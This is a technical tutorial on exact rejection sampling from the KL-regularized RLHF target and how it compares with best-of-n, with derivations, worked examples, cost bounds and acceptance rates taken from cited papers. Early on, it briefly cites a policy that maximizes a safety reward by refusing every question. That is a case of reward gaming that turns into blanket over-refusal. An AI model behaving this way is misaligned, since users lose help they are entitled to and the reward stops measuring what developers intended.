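# Exact rejection sampling from the KL-regularized optimal policy, compared with best-of-n

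## The target distribution, best-of-n and two meanings of rejection sampling

Exact rejection sampling is a way to draw text from an improved version of a language model without training that version. It draws complete responses from the original model, scores them, and keeps each one with a probability that depends on its score. With the right probabilities, the kept responses exactly follow the target distribution of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for fitting language models to human preferences. RLHF itself only approximates this distribution. Best-of-n, a simpler and much more common procedure, draws a fixed number of responses and returns the one with the highest score. Many papers also call this "rejection sampling", although its output follows a different distribution.

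### The reference policy and the reward model

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y, where a response is the whole text from the first token (a word or piece of a word) to the last. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy and written π(y|x). The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before it is optimized for reward, usually after some fine-tuning on example answers.

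A reward model r(x, y) scores a response y to a prompt x, with higher scores for better responses. The score may represent human preferences or, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes, correctness in mathematics and coding. To model preferences, developers have people compare pairs of responses, then fit r so that the difference between two scores predicts which response a person will prefer. In *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI system that answers questions using a web browser, a one-point lead means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer in about 73% of comparisons. Only differences between scores matter on such a scale, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences.

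### The KL-regularized objective

Expected reward alone is a poor objective because a policy that maximizes it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With an imperfect reward, the results can be absurd. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a safety reward, which a policy tends to maximize by refusing every question.

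The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

In words, draw responses from π, ask how many times likelier π makes each one than π_ref does, and average the logarithms. The result is zero when the two policies agree everywhere and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π can produce a response that π_ref cannot. It is also not symmetric, so the order of the arguments matters. The KL-regularized objective, for a given prompt, is then to choose the π that maximizes

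J(π) = E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from π. The temperature β, a positive number, sets how much reward a given departure from the reference policy must earn to be worthwhile.

### Its solution

This maximization has a closed-form solution. Lambert (2026) derives it line by line in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and the short version of the derivation takes three steps.

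J(π) = E_π[ r − β · log(π / π_ref) ]

= −β · E_π[ log( π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)) ) ]

= −β · KL(π ‖ π_β) + β · log Z(x)

The first line writes the KL divergence out as an average over π. The second takes out the factor −β and moves the reward inside the logarithm. The quantity π_ref·exp(r/β) resembles a probability distribution over responses but does not sum to one, so the third line divides it by its sum:

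Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) does not depend on π, so only the KL term remains to be minimized, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_β. The optimal policy is therefore π_β, the tilted target. It multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β)/Z, the response's density ratio. The normalizer Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy.

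The last line of the derivation also shows that the maximum of J is β·log Z, and that any policy π falls short of it by β·KL(π ‖ π_β).

A toy case with three possible responses shows the effect. The last column belongs to best-of-n, with n = 4.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Tilted target, β = 1 | Tilted target, β = 0.25 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.900 | 0.739 | 0.025 | 0.656 |
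| B | 1 | 0.090 | 0.201 | 0.138 | 0.304 |
| C | 2 | 0.010 | 0.061 | 0.837 | 0.039 |

As β grows without limit, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response, so the target approaches the reference policy. As β shrinks towards zero, the target concentrates on the highest-reward response the reference policy can produce. At β = 0.25, the toy target already puts most of its probability on that response.

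β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the reward, since doubling both leaves the target unchanged. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, gives β = 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.005 for the larger ones, with standardized rewards. Taken at face value, β = 0.01 means that one extra unit of standardized reward multiplies a response's weight by e^100. That target is almost the same as always giving the top-scoring answer, and Meta's 200 to 400 training iterations are very unlikely to have come close to it. Consistent with this, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that in practice an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with simply stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. The objective defines the tilted target, but that target shouldn't be taken as a description of the models RLHF produces.

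### The target as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the formula for the tilted target as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the target as the posterior. This reading is literal if a judge approves each response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. Subtracting r_max keeps the probability at or below one, and the constant factor it introduces cancels when the distribution is normalized. The tilted target is then the distribution of reference-policy responses that the judge approves.

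On this reading, RLHF training is variational inference, which searches the distributions a neural network can represent for one close to the posterior. The other classic approach is to draw samples from the posterior. Korbak and colleagues stress that choosing the target is separate from approximating it, and that either can fail on its own. The target may not express what people want, or training may not reach the target. An exact sampler removes only the second kind of failure.

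It is debatable whether a spread-out target is desirable. Someone who asks for a translation wants the best one, not a random draw from the good ones. Korbak and colleagues grant that there is a case for this view, but reply that a full distribution lets one measure the model's uncertainty and that the single most probable output is often poor. These are stronger reasons for wanting some distribution than for wanting this particular one, and a developer who values variety could reward it directly. Distrust of the reward model seems a better reason for choosing this target, because a penalty for leaving the reference policy limits how far errors in r can shift the output. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing settings such as the size of this penalty.

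### Why nobody can compute Z by summing

Sampling from the target distribution is not straightforward, because Z is a sum over every possible response and the number of responses grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10^447 texts of 100 tokens. Each prompt also has its own Z. Simply adjusting the model's next-token probabilities does not work either, because the reward is assigned only to complete responses.

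Since Z is an average over the reference policy, it can be estimated from a sample of responses, but the estimate can be bad. In the toy case at β = 0.25, response C accounts for 84% of Z but has only a 1% chance of being drawn each time, so a sample of ten responses will miss it about 90% of the time.

### Best-of-n and total variation distance

Best-of-n doesn't need Z. It draws n responses independently from the reference policy, scores them, and returns the one with the highest reward. It has no β, so the strength of optimization depends on n, with diminishing returns as n grows. Only the order of the scores matters, so widening the gap between a good response and a slightly better one has no effect on best-of-n, though it can change the tilted target a great deal.

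Best-of-n works well for such a simple method. *WebGPT* sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one its reward model scored highest. With the largest model, human raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model reached only 58%. The paper suggests several possible explanations, including that best-of-n uses more computation on each question and that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings.

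Comparing the output of such a procedure with the tilted target takes a measure of distance, and KL divergence is awkward here because it can be infinite. Total variation distance is easier to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions p and q give to any event, and it equals half the summed differences over single responses:

TV(p, q) = max over events E of |p(E) − q(E)| = ½ · Σ_y |p(y) − q(y)|

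Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no response in common. If a sampler's output distribution is within 0.01 of the target, the chance that a response is false, or rude, or over 500 words long differs from the target's by at most one percentage point. In the toy case, best-of-4 and the target at β = 1 are about 0.10 apart, which is the difference in their probabilities of producing response B.

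### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

In statistics, the term "rejection sampling" goes back to a method for drawing random numbers from a given distribution, which von Neumann described in *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* (1951). The method proposes a candidate, accepts it with a probability proportional to the desired density at that point, and otherwise tries again. It starts from a specified target distribution, and the acceptance rule makes the output follow that target. The simplest instance for language models is a content filter that discards unacceptable responses and draws again. Its output follows the reference policy conditioned on acceptability, and Korbak and colleagues call it rejection sampling in this sense.

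The RLHF literature mostly uses "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n. *WebGPT* has the heading "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) uses the term for drawing k responses, most often 16, and selecting among them with a preference model. Anthropic's researchers deployed this method to collect another 52,000 helpfulness comparisons from crowdworkers. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) still treats the two terms as synonyms.

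Others use "rejection sampling" for a procedure that includes training. In *Llama 2*, Meta's team sampled K answers per prompt and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring one. They sampled only from their 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller ones on its selected answers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) and Lambert use "best-of-n" for selecting a response when a user asks, and "rejection sampling" for selecting responses and then training on them. *B-STaR* (2024), a paper on models that learn from their own reasoning, uses "rejection sampling fine-tuning" to mean training on the sampled responses that reach the correct answer.

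Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) specify in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* that by "rejection sampling" they mean the statistical method. They object that best-of-n relies too heavily on the reward model because nothing in it keeps the output near the reference policy. This is somewhat overstated, since a small n does keep it near. From here on, "rejection sampling" refers only to the statistical method, and picking the top scorer is always called "best-of-n".

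### What samples from the target are good for

Samples from the tilted target are most directly useful as answers. Many of the strongest models are available only through an interface that returns text and keeps the weights private, so outsiders cannot train them by reinforcement learning. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, propose sampling from the tilted target of such a model instead. Their method is approximate. It runs several attempts at a task in parallel, repeatedly dropping the weak ones and copying the promising ones. They consider exact sampling impossible here because the interface generally withholds the model's full log-probabilities and because long tasks have a vast number of possible action sequences. Missing log-probabilities do not always prevent exact sampling, however. The density ratio exp(r/β)/Z does not contain π_ref(y|x), so an accept-or-reject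 test needs only responses and rewards, provided that the highest reward is known. The number of possible action sequences is harder to deal with.

Samples from the target can also serve as training data. Liu and colleagues argue that a policy meant to match the target should learn from pairs of responses drawn from the target, whereas the usual preference datasets come from a mixture of other models. They produce such pairs by rejection sampling with an estimated bound.

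Finally, exact samples help diagnose problems in trained policies. If a model trained with a given reward and β behaves badly, its developers cannot tell from the model alone whether the objective or the optimization is at fault. Samples from the tilted target, even for a handful of prompts, show how the optimum of that objective behaves, so if they have the same defect, optimizing the same objective better will not remove it.

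## The acceptance test when the highest reward is known

In the Bayesian reading of the tilted target, a judge approves some responses at random. This suggests an algorithm that draws responses from the reference policy and returns the first one the judge approves. The algorithm can use a random number in place of the judge to decide whether to accept each response.

### The algorithm

For a prompt x, a temperature β and a highest possible reward r_max:

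1. Draw a complete response y from π_ref and compute its reward r(x, y).
2. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. If u < exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β), return y. Otherwise discard y and go back to step 1.

A response with reward r_max always passes. A response whose reward is β lower passes with probability 1/e, or about 37%, and each further drop of β divides the probability by e again, so it never reaches zero.

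Each sampled response needs a new random number, even when the same response comes up twice. A program may store a response's reward and reuse it, but it must not reuse the earlier decision to accept or reject the response.

### Why the output is exact, and where Z cancels

Von Neumann's general method accepts a candidate with probability equal to its density ratio divided by a constant. As Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, put the condition, the constant must be at least as large as every density ratio. The smallest such constant is the bound M. For the tilted target, the density ratio is exp(r/β)/Z and M is exp(r_max/β)/Z, so the acceptance probability is

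[ exp(r/β) / Z ] / [ exp(r_max/β) / Z ] = exp((r − r_max)/β)

Z divides both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Liu and colleagues derive their acceptance rule the same way. Shin, Jun and Pang (2026), in *Uniform Race*, express the point in terms of the unnormalized weight, which here is exp(r/β). The sampler needs an upper bound on that weight, and this bound equals Z·M. Knowing r_max is enough to compute the product, even when Z and M are unknown.

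The proof that accepted responses follow the target takes a few lines. The chance that a single round draws a particular y and accepts it is

P(draw y and accept) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β)

= π_β(y|x) · Z(x) · exp(−r_max/β)

= π_β(y|x) / M

The second line uses the definition of the target, by which π_ref·exp(r/β) equals Z·π_β. Summing the last line over all responses gives the acceptance rate, 1/M, because the target probabilities add up to one. Dividing by that rate gives the distribution of a response once it has passed:

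P(y | accept) = π_β(y|x)

Repeating the round until a response is accepted still gives a sample from π_β(·|x). The probability that the first acceptance comes on draw k and returns y is (1 − 1/M)^(k−1) · π_β(y|x)/M, which sums over k to π_β(y|x). This expression is a product of a factor in k and a factor in y, so the number of draws is independent of the response, and a response that took forty draws is no better on average than one accepted on the first.

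The proof can also be pictured as a row of columns, one for each response. Each column is as wide as the response's reference probability and is filled up to height exp(r/β), with a ceiling over all the columns at height exp(r_max/β). Steps 1 and 2 together pick a random point under the ceiling, and step 3 keeps the point if it lands in a filled area. The filled area of a column is π_ref·exp(r/β), which is proportional to the response's target probability. The total filled area is Z, which the algorithm never has to compute.

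### An example with four responses

Take a prompt with four possible responses, β = 1 and r_max = 3. The normalizer is

Z = 0.5·e⁰ + 0.3·e¹ + 0.15·e² + 0.05·e³ ≈ 0.500 + 0.815 + 1.108 + 1.004 ≈ 3.428

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Density ratio | Acceptance probability | Accepted, per 10,000 draws | Tilted target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.292 | 0.050 | 249 | 0.146 |
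| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.793 | 0.135 | 406 | 0.238 |
| C | 2 | 0.15 | 2.155 | 0.368 | 552 | 0.323 |
| D | 3 | 0.05 | 5.859 | 1.000 | 500 | 0.293 |

The test accepts about 1,707 of 10,000 draws, a rate of 0.171, so each accepted response takes 5.9 draws on average. Dividing each count by 1,707 reproduces the last column. Response D always passes, but C is the more common output because the reference policy produces C three times as often as D.

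The mean reward rises from 0.75 under the reference policy to 1.763 under the target. The target's KL divergence from the reference is the average log density ratio. This equals the mean reward divided by β, minus log Z, which gives 1.763 − 1.232 = 0.531. The target's KL-regularized objective is therefore 1.763 − 0.531 = 1.232, which is the maximum, β·log Z, compared with 0.75 for the reference policy.

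In a typical run, the first draw might be A with u = 0.62. This is above A's acceptance probability of 0.050, so the sampler rejects it. It also rejects the second draw, B with u = 0.31, because B's acceptance probability is 0.135, and the third, A again with u = 0.47. The fourth draw is C with u = 0.22, which is below C's acceptance probability of 0.368, so the sampler returns C without having drawn D.

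Another run might begin with A and u = 0.03. The sampler then returns A, the worst available response, without drawing another. Best-of-n would return A only if all n draws were A. But the target gives A a probability of 14.6%, so an exact sampler must return it that often. An objection to this outcome is an objection to the target, or to the choice of β = 1, rather than to the algorithm.

The average of 5.9 draws depends on Z as well as on the ceiling. *Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same test for a language model, where the denominator can be any constant at or above the largest exp(r/β), and gives that constant as the expected number of draws. This holds only when Z = 1. In the example the constant is e³, or about 20.09, and the true average is 20.09/3.428 = 5.9. Adding one to every reward would multiply the constant by e but would not change the sampler, because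 the test contains only the difference r − r_max.

### A loose limit wastes draws and does no other harm

The proof does not require r_max to be the reward of an actual response. If we replace r_max with a higher number b, the probability of drawing y and accepting it becomes π_β(y|x)·Z·exp(−b/β). The factor Z·exp(−b/β) is smaller than before but still the same for every response, so it cancels when we divide by the acceptance rate. In the picture, a higher ceiling adds empty space above the columns without changing the filled areas.

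With b = 4 in the example, the four acceptance probabilities fall to 0.018, 0.050, 0.135 and 0.368. Out of 10,000 draws, the test accepts about 92, 149, 203 and 184 of the four responses. The proportions are unchanged, but the total is only 628, so each accepted sample takes 15.9 draws on average instead of 5.9. In general, setting the limit b above r_max multiplies the expected number of draws by exp((b − r_max)/β). If b is one unit too high, that factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so a loose limit can make the sampler useless even though it only wastes draws.

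In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) address this problem for a reward that lies between two fixed limits. They apply the test to each step of generation, using the upper limit as the ceiling, and prove that the result is exact for the value estimates they use. They also note that the upper limit may be far above any reward the model achieves. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) likewise say that guessing too high wastes computation. If the limit is too low, however, the formula gives acceptance probabilities above one and the proof no longer holds.

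Some rewards have a maximum that is known before sampling. In the programming experiments of Li and colleagues, a program earns 1 if it passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, so r_max is 1. The sampler returns every passing program it draws, and returns a failing one with probability exp(−1/β). If the reference policy passes the tests 20% of the time and β = 0.25, the sampler accepts a failing program with probability 0.018. It needs 4.7 draws on average to return a program, and 93% of the returned programs pass.

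As β shrinks to zero, the sampler keeps only passing programs and needs 5 draws on average. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) call this special case constrained sampling in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. Its target is the reference policy conditioned on a reward of 1. If the tests are trustworthy, there is little reason to use a larger β here, since it would save hardly any draws. However, a sampler that keeps only passing programs never stops if the reference policy cannot solve the problem.

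Learned reward models are less convenient because their rewards may have no built-in ceiling. Liu and colleagues, for example, use the log-odds of beating a baseline response, which have none. A highest reward still exists if responses have a maximum length, because the number of possible responses is then finite. Language models with such a limit therefore avoid a problem that Block and Polyanskiy describe for more general distributions, where the density ratio can grow without limit and exact sampling can be impossible. The practical difficulty is that the highest reward may be unknown.

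### What the test requires

The sampler needs only draws from the reference policy, a reward for each draw and a valid upper limit on the reward, so the model's weights, gradients and log-probabilities can stay private. Li and colleagues assume no access to probabilities or fine-tuning, so that their method can run through a commercial interface. They require embeddings (numerical summaries of the text that a model computes), but only because their scorer is a small linear function of them, and a scorer that reads plain text would not need them.

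Changing the objective also requires no retraining. A developer can change β or the reward model between requests, and can reuse stored responses by testing them again with fresh random numbers. The sampler does not give the target probability of the response it returns, because calculating that requires both log-probabilities and Z. However, the acceptance rate can be used to estimate Z. In the example, the estimate is 0.1707 × e³ ≈ 3.43.

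The draws can also run in parallel. Block and Polyanskiy test a whole batch and return an arbitrary accepted draw. The test already favors high rewards, so returning the accepted draw with the highest reward would favor them twice. Returning whichever finishes generating first would favor short responses. Fixing the order of the draws in advance and returning the first accepted one in that order avoids both biases.

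### What "exact" covers

Rohatgi and colleagues call the procedure outcome-level rejection sampling and describe it as an exact sampler for the KL-regularized optimum or, more precisely, one that can reach any chosen approximation error. That qualification applies to a version that stops after a fixed number of draws. With a valid upper limit on the reward and no cap on the draws, the output follows its target distribution exactly. The target depends on the particular reward, β and proposal distribution used.

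The sampler uses whatever reward the scorer produces, whether or not it is accurate. If the scorer is random, like a language model that grades the same answer differently on different occasions, the sampler still has an exact target, but the target depends on the average of exp(r/β) rather than on the average reward r. A response whose scores vary therefore gets more weight than one that always receives their average. At β = 1, a response that scores 0 or 3 with equal probability has an average reward of 1.5, but its average weight is (1 + 20.09)/2 = 10.5, the weight of a response that always scores 2.36.

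The proposal distribution is the one the software samples from, which often differs from the model's own distribution. Decoding temperature, which is unrelated to β, sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities. Top-k sampling discards all but the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Liu and colleagues drew their candidates at a decoding temperature of 0.7 with top-k at 40, and Li and colleagues used 0.8 with top-p at 0.95. An acceptance test on such draws tilts the sharpened and truncated distribution, and its KL penalty measures distance from that distribution rather than from the model's own.

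If a top-k setting made response D impossible in the example and left the other three in proportion, the sampler would return A, B and C with probabilities 0.206, 0.336 and 0.457. The mean reward would fall from 1.763 to 1.251, and the total variation distance from the original target would be 0.293, even though the reference policy gives D only 5% of the time. In general, the target must give zero probability to any response that the proposal cannot produce, which Shin and colleagues state as an assumption. Given log-probabilities and a new upper limit, a developer could correct for a changed decoding temperature by including the ratio of the two policies in the acceptance test. No such factor can correct for truncation, because the sampler cannot accept a response that it never draws.

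Very unlikely tokens often derail a text, so a developer may sensibly treat the truncated policy as the reference. But truncation is a mistake when the samples are used to diagnose a policy trained by RLHF with a KL penalty that used the model's full probabilities. The developer must then sample at a decoding temperature of 1 without truncation, or they will be comparing the trained policy with the optimum of a different objective.

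## How many draws an exact sample costs

An exact sample takes M draws from the reference policy on average, where M is the largest density ratio of any response. In the four-response example, M is 5.9. The best response the reference policy can produce determines M, however rarely the policy produces it, so a single unlikely response can make every sample take hundreds of times more draws.

### The acceptance rate and the spread around it

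The acceptance rate is the average chance of passing the test over the reference policy:

acceptance rate = E_ref[ exp((r(x, y) − r_max)/β) ] = Z(x) · exp(−r_max/β) = 1/M

Each draw is an independent trial with this chance of success, so the number of draws up to and including the first acceptance follows a geometric distribution. Its mean is M, and its standard deviation is nearly as large. When M is large, half of all runs finish within about 0.69M draws, but 37% take more than M and 5% take more than 3M. Past rejections don't affect how many more draws a run will need, so after 800 rejections at M = 800, the sampler still needs 800 more on average.

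The chance that n draws are all rejected is (1 − 1/M)^n, which is at most e^(−n/M). Block and Polyanskiy conclude that n = M·log(1/δ) draws yield an acceptance with probability at least 1 − δ, so a 99% chance takes 4.6·M draws and a 99.9% chance takes 6.9·M. A sampler that stops after n draws needs a fallback for when all of them are rejected. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) uses a fresh draw from the reference policy.

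### One rare response can set the price

The response with the highest reward, y*, also has the highest density ratio, so

M = π_β(y*|x) / π_ref(y*|x)

In the four-response example, y* is D.

Now take a probability of 0.0001 away from A and give it to a fifth response, E, with a reward of 8. With β still at 1,

Z ≈ 3.428 − 0.0001 + 0.0001·e⁸ ≈ 3.726

M = e⁸/Z ≈ 2,981/3.726 ≈ 800

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Acceptance probability without E | Acceptance probability with E | Accepted, per million draws | New target |
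|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4999 | 0.050 | 0.0003 | 168 | 0.134 |
| B | 1 | 0.3000 | 0.135 | 0.0009 | 274 | 0.219 |
| C | 2 | 0.1500 | 0.368 | 0.0025 | 372 | 0.297 |
| D | 3 | 0.0500 | 1.000 | 0.0067 | 337 | 0.270 |
| E | 8 | 0.0001 | – | 1.0000 | 100 | 0.080 |

The sampler now accepts about 1,250 draws in a million, or one in 800. E has 8% of the probability under the target, 800 times its share under the reference policy. The sampler already accepts E every time it appears, so it can raise E's share only by rejecting nearly all other responses. The number of draws is independent of the response returned, so the 92% of runs that never draw E also take 800 draws on average.

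The number of draws rises 137-fold, but the maximum of the KL-regularized objective, β·log Z, rises only from 1.232 to 1.315. The old four-response target is only 0.08 from the new one in total variation distance, so clipping the highest density ratios is an attractive remedy. Still, if E is the one correct proof among thousands of failed attempts, getting it in 8% of the output may be well worth the extra draws.

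### No other acceptance rule is cheaper

It is natural to hope that a cleverer rule could avoid this waste, but none that works through draws one at a time can. *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers* (2024) contains a short proof. Let K be the position of the draw that the sampler returns, and let y_k be the k-th draw. If the sampler is exact, it returns y* with the target probability, so

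π_β(y*|x) = Σ_k P(K = k and y_k = y*)

≤ Σ_k P(K ≥ k and y_k = y*)

= Σ_k P(K ≥ k) · π_ref(y*|x)

= E[K] · π_ref(y*|x)

The third line holds because whether the sampler reaches draw k depends only on earlier draws, so it is independent of the value of draw k. Dividing by π_ref(y*|x) gives E[K] ≥ M. The ordinary acceptance test meets this limit exactly. An exact method that needs fewer than M draws on average must therefore use something other than complete draws from the reference policy, such as a better proposal distribution or information about partial responses.

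The proof strengthens an older lower limit based on the KL divergence. The logarithm of M is

log M = max over y of log[ π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = r_max/β − log Z(x)

This is the maximum divergence of the target from the reference policy, also known as the Rényi divergence of order infinity. The Rényi divergences are a family of measures that give more weight to the largest density ratios as their order rises, and the KL divergence is the member of order 1. KL is the average of the log density ratio over the target, and an average cannot exceed a maximum, so

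M ≥ exp( KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) )

This floor can be far below the true mean number of draws. In the four-response example, the KL is 0.531 and the floor is 1.7 draws, but the true mean is 5.9. Adding E raises the KL to 0.947 and the floor to 2.6, while the true mean rises to 800. E has little effect on the KL because it holds only 8% of the target, but it alone determines M.

For a pass-or-fail filter, however, the lower bound is exact. If the reference policy passes with probability p, every passing response has the same density ratio, 1/p, so the average and maximum of its logarithm are equal. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) derive this as KL = −log(acceptance rate) in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*.

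The floor is useful mainly because developers routinely measure KL during training, whereas M is hard to measure. Xiong and colleagues report, citing Anthropic's work, that the KL from the initial model can exceed 25 during RLHF. An exact sample from a tilted target at that distance would take at least e^25 draws, or about 72 billion. A tilted target with the same average reward as the trained policy might have a lower KL and need fewer draws, because tilted targets reach any given average reward with the smallest possible KL. But even at a KL of 15, the floor would be over three million draws.

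### Two upper limits on the cost

If all rewards for a prompt lie within a range R, then Z is at least exp((r_max − R)/β), and so

M ≤ exp(R/β)

The expected number of draws comes close to this worst case when the reference policy almost always produces responses with the lowest reward. The average reward under the reference policy gives a tighter limit. Z is at least exp(E_ref[r]/β), because the average of an exponential is never below the exponential of the average, so M is at most exp((r_max − E_ref[r])/β). In the four-response example, the reward range gives a limit of 20.1 draws and the average reward gives 9.5.

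Xiong and colleagues consider a case in which r_max exceeds β·log Z by 1 and β is 0.1. The acceptance rate is then e^(−10), or about 0.00005, so each exact sample takes about 22,000 draws on average. With the same gap and β = 1, it would take about 2.7 draws.

The other limit doesn't depend on β. The top-scoring responses alone contribute π_ref(top)·exp(r_max/β) to Z, where π_ref(top) is their combined probability under the reference policy. Dividing exp(r_max/β) by Z then gives

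M ≤ 1/π_ref(top)

As β approaches zero, the other responses stop mattering and M approaches this limit. The sampler is then simply waiting for a top-scoring response.

| β | Mean draws without E | Mean draws with E | E's share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 33 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 5.9 | 800 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 13.0 | 9,662 | 97% |
| 0.25 | 18.9 | 10,000 | over 99.99% |
| limit as β → 0 | 20 | 10,000 | 100% |

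At β = 2, E holds only 0.3% of the target's probability but already multiplies the number of draws by twelve. Below β = 0.5, lowering β further adds few draws, because the number is already near its maximum.

The range limit alone can therefore be misleading. Madhow and colleagues use a limit of this kind, for a sampler that applies the test at every step of generation, to argue that rejection sampling is computationally infeasible when β is small. One of their tasks shows how loose the limit can be for complete responses. They asked LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens, for a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C. Each correct first letter earned a reward of 1/3. Without guidance, the average reward was 0.766, which is possible only if about 30% or more of the stories had all three letters right. Exact sampling of whole stories would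 therefore take at most about 3.4 draws on average at any β, while the range limit, exp(R/β), is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### Long responses

A response's density ratio is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that M can therefore reach 2^H for a response of H tokens, even when the target at most doubles the probability of each next token. Sampling one token at a time would avoid the product, but it requires predicting the final reward from an unfinished response.

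A simplified model that Rohatgi and colleagues use for another purpose shows how fast M grows. Suppose that each token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, each 1 earns one point, and β = 1. The target then produces a 1 with probability 0.731 at every position, so each 1 contributes a factor of 1.462 to the density ratio. The all-1s response has the highest reward, so M = 1.462^H. That is 45 draws for 10 tokens and about 3 × 10^16 for 100, where the KL floor is only 66,000. The all-1s response determines the M used for every draw, even though the target produces it only about once in 40 trillion samples.

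Xiong and colleagues describe the same difficulty as a density ratio that often grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Length alone does not raise M. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.25, M is at most e^4, or about 55, for responses of any length. The number of draws grows with length when longer responses can earn more reward, or when a requirement has to hold from beginning to end. If each step of an argument is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others, finding a fully correct argument takes about 8 draws on average for 20 steps and 1.4 billion for 200. A requirement to mention a certain word somewhere takes fewer draws as the text gets longer, because the word has more chances to appear.

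### Rewards without an upper limit

If the reward has no upper bound, the acceptance test has no valid ceiling. Suppose that rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed and that β equals their standard deviation. Rewards under the tilted target are then also normal, with the same standard deviation and a mean one standard deviation higher, and the target's KL from the reference policy is just 0.5. But the density ratio grows exponentially with the reward, so M is infinite. By the lower bound proved above, no exact sampler that examines draws one at a time can have a finite average number of draws.

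Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, give an example with two Poisson distributions, which describe how many random events occur in a fixed period. The reference has a mean of 10 and the target has a mean of 11. The two look almost alike, but the density ratio at a count of x is 1.1^x/e, which grows without limit as x increases.

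A length limit on responses keeps M finite, but M may still depend on responses that hardly affect the output. If rewards follow the same normal distribution up to some maximum, M is about 33 when the maximum lies four standard deviations above the mean, 245 at six and 1,800 at eight. The target has only about a 0.1% chance of a reward more than four standard deviations above the reference mean, yet moving the maximum from four to eight standard deviations raises M 55-fold.

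### Acceptance rates measured on language models

Several measurements come from pass-or-fail filters, where the acceptance rate is how often the model's output meets the requirement. Kim and colleagues generated 30-token texts with Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and kept those containing "amazing". They also gave gloomy openings to a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories, and accepted a story only if a sentiment classifier scored its last sentence above 0.98 for positivity. Eikema and colleagues kept texts from the smallest GPT-2 that contained "Wikileaks", and measured how often a GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies wrote about scientists.

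| Source | Requirement | Acceptance rate | Mean draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Contains "amazing" | 0.0023 | 435 |
| Kim and colleagues | Positive ending | 0.005 | 200 |
| Eikema and colleagues | Contains "Wikileaks" | about 0.0001 | about 10,000 |
| Eikema and colleagues | Biography of a scientist | 0.018 | 56 |
| Eikema and colleagues | Biography of a female scientist | 0.0014 | 714 |

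All of these models are small and old by current standards, and the researchers chose requirements that the models seldom meet. The figures show how many draws a sample takes when the requirement is rarely met, and do not predict the number for a typical prompt and a learned reward model.

Eikema and colleagues also wanted a less extreme target, in which every biography is about a scientist and half are about women. Female scientists make up 50% of this target and 0.14% of the reference policy. Exact sampling from the reference policy would take 0.5/0.0014, or about 360 draws, because the rarest group still determines the number.

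Kim and colleagues greatly raised these acceptance rates, to 0.416 for "amazing" and 0.306 for positive endings, by training a better proposal distribution for each task. Every accepted text still met the requirement, but the output no longer followed the original target exactly, because their filter does not correct for the change of proposal. Prompting Gemma to use "amazing" also raised acceptance, but the output followed the target less closely than it did with the trained proposal. The prompted texts were less varied and tended to put the word near the beginning.

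### Total compute and waiting time

Running the draws in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the work. With batches of b draws, the average number of rounds is

1 / (1 − (1 − 1/M)^b)

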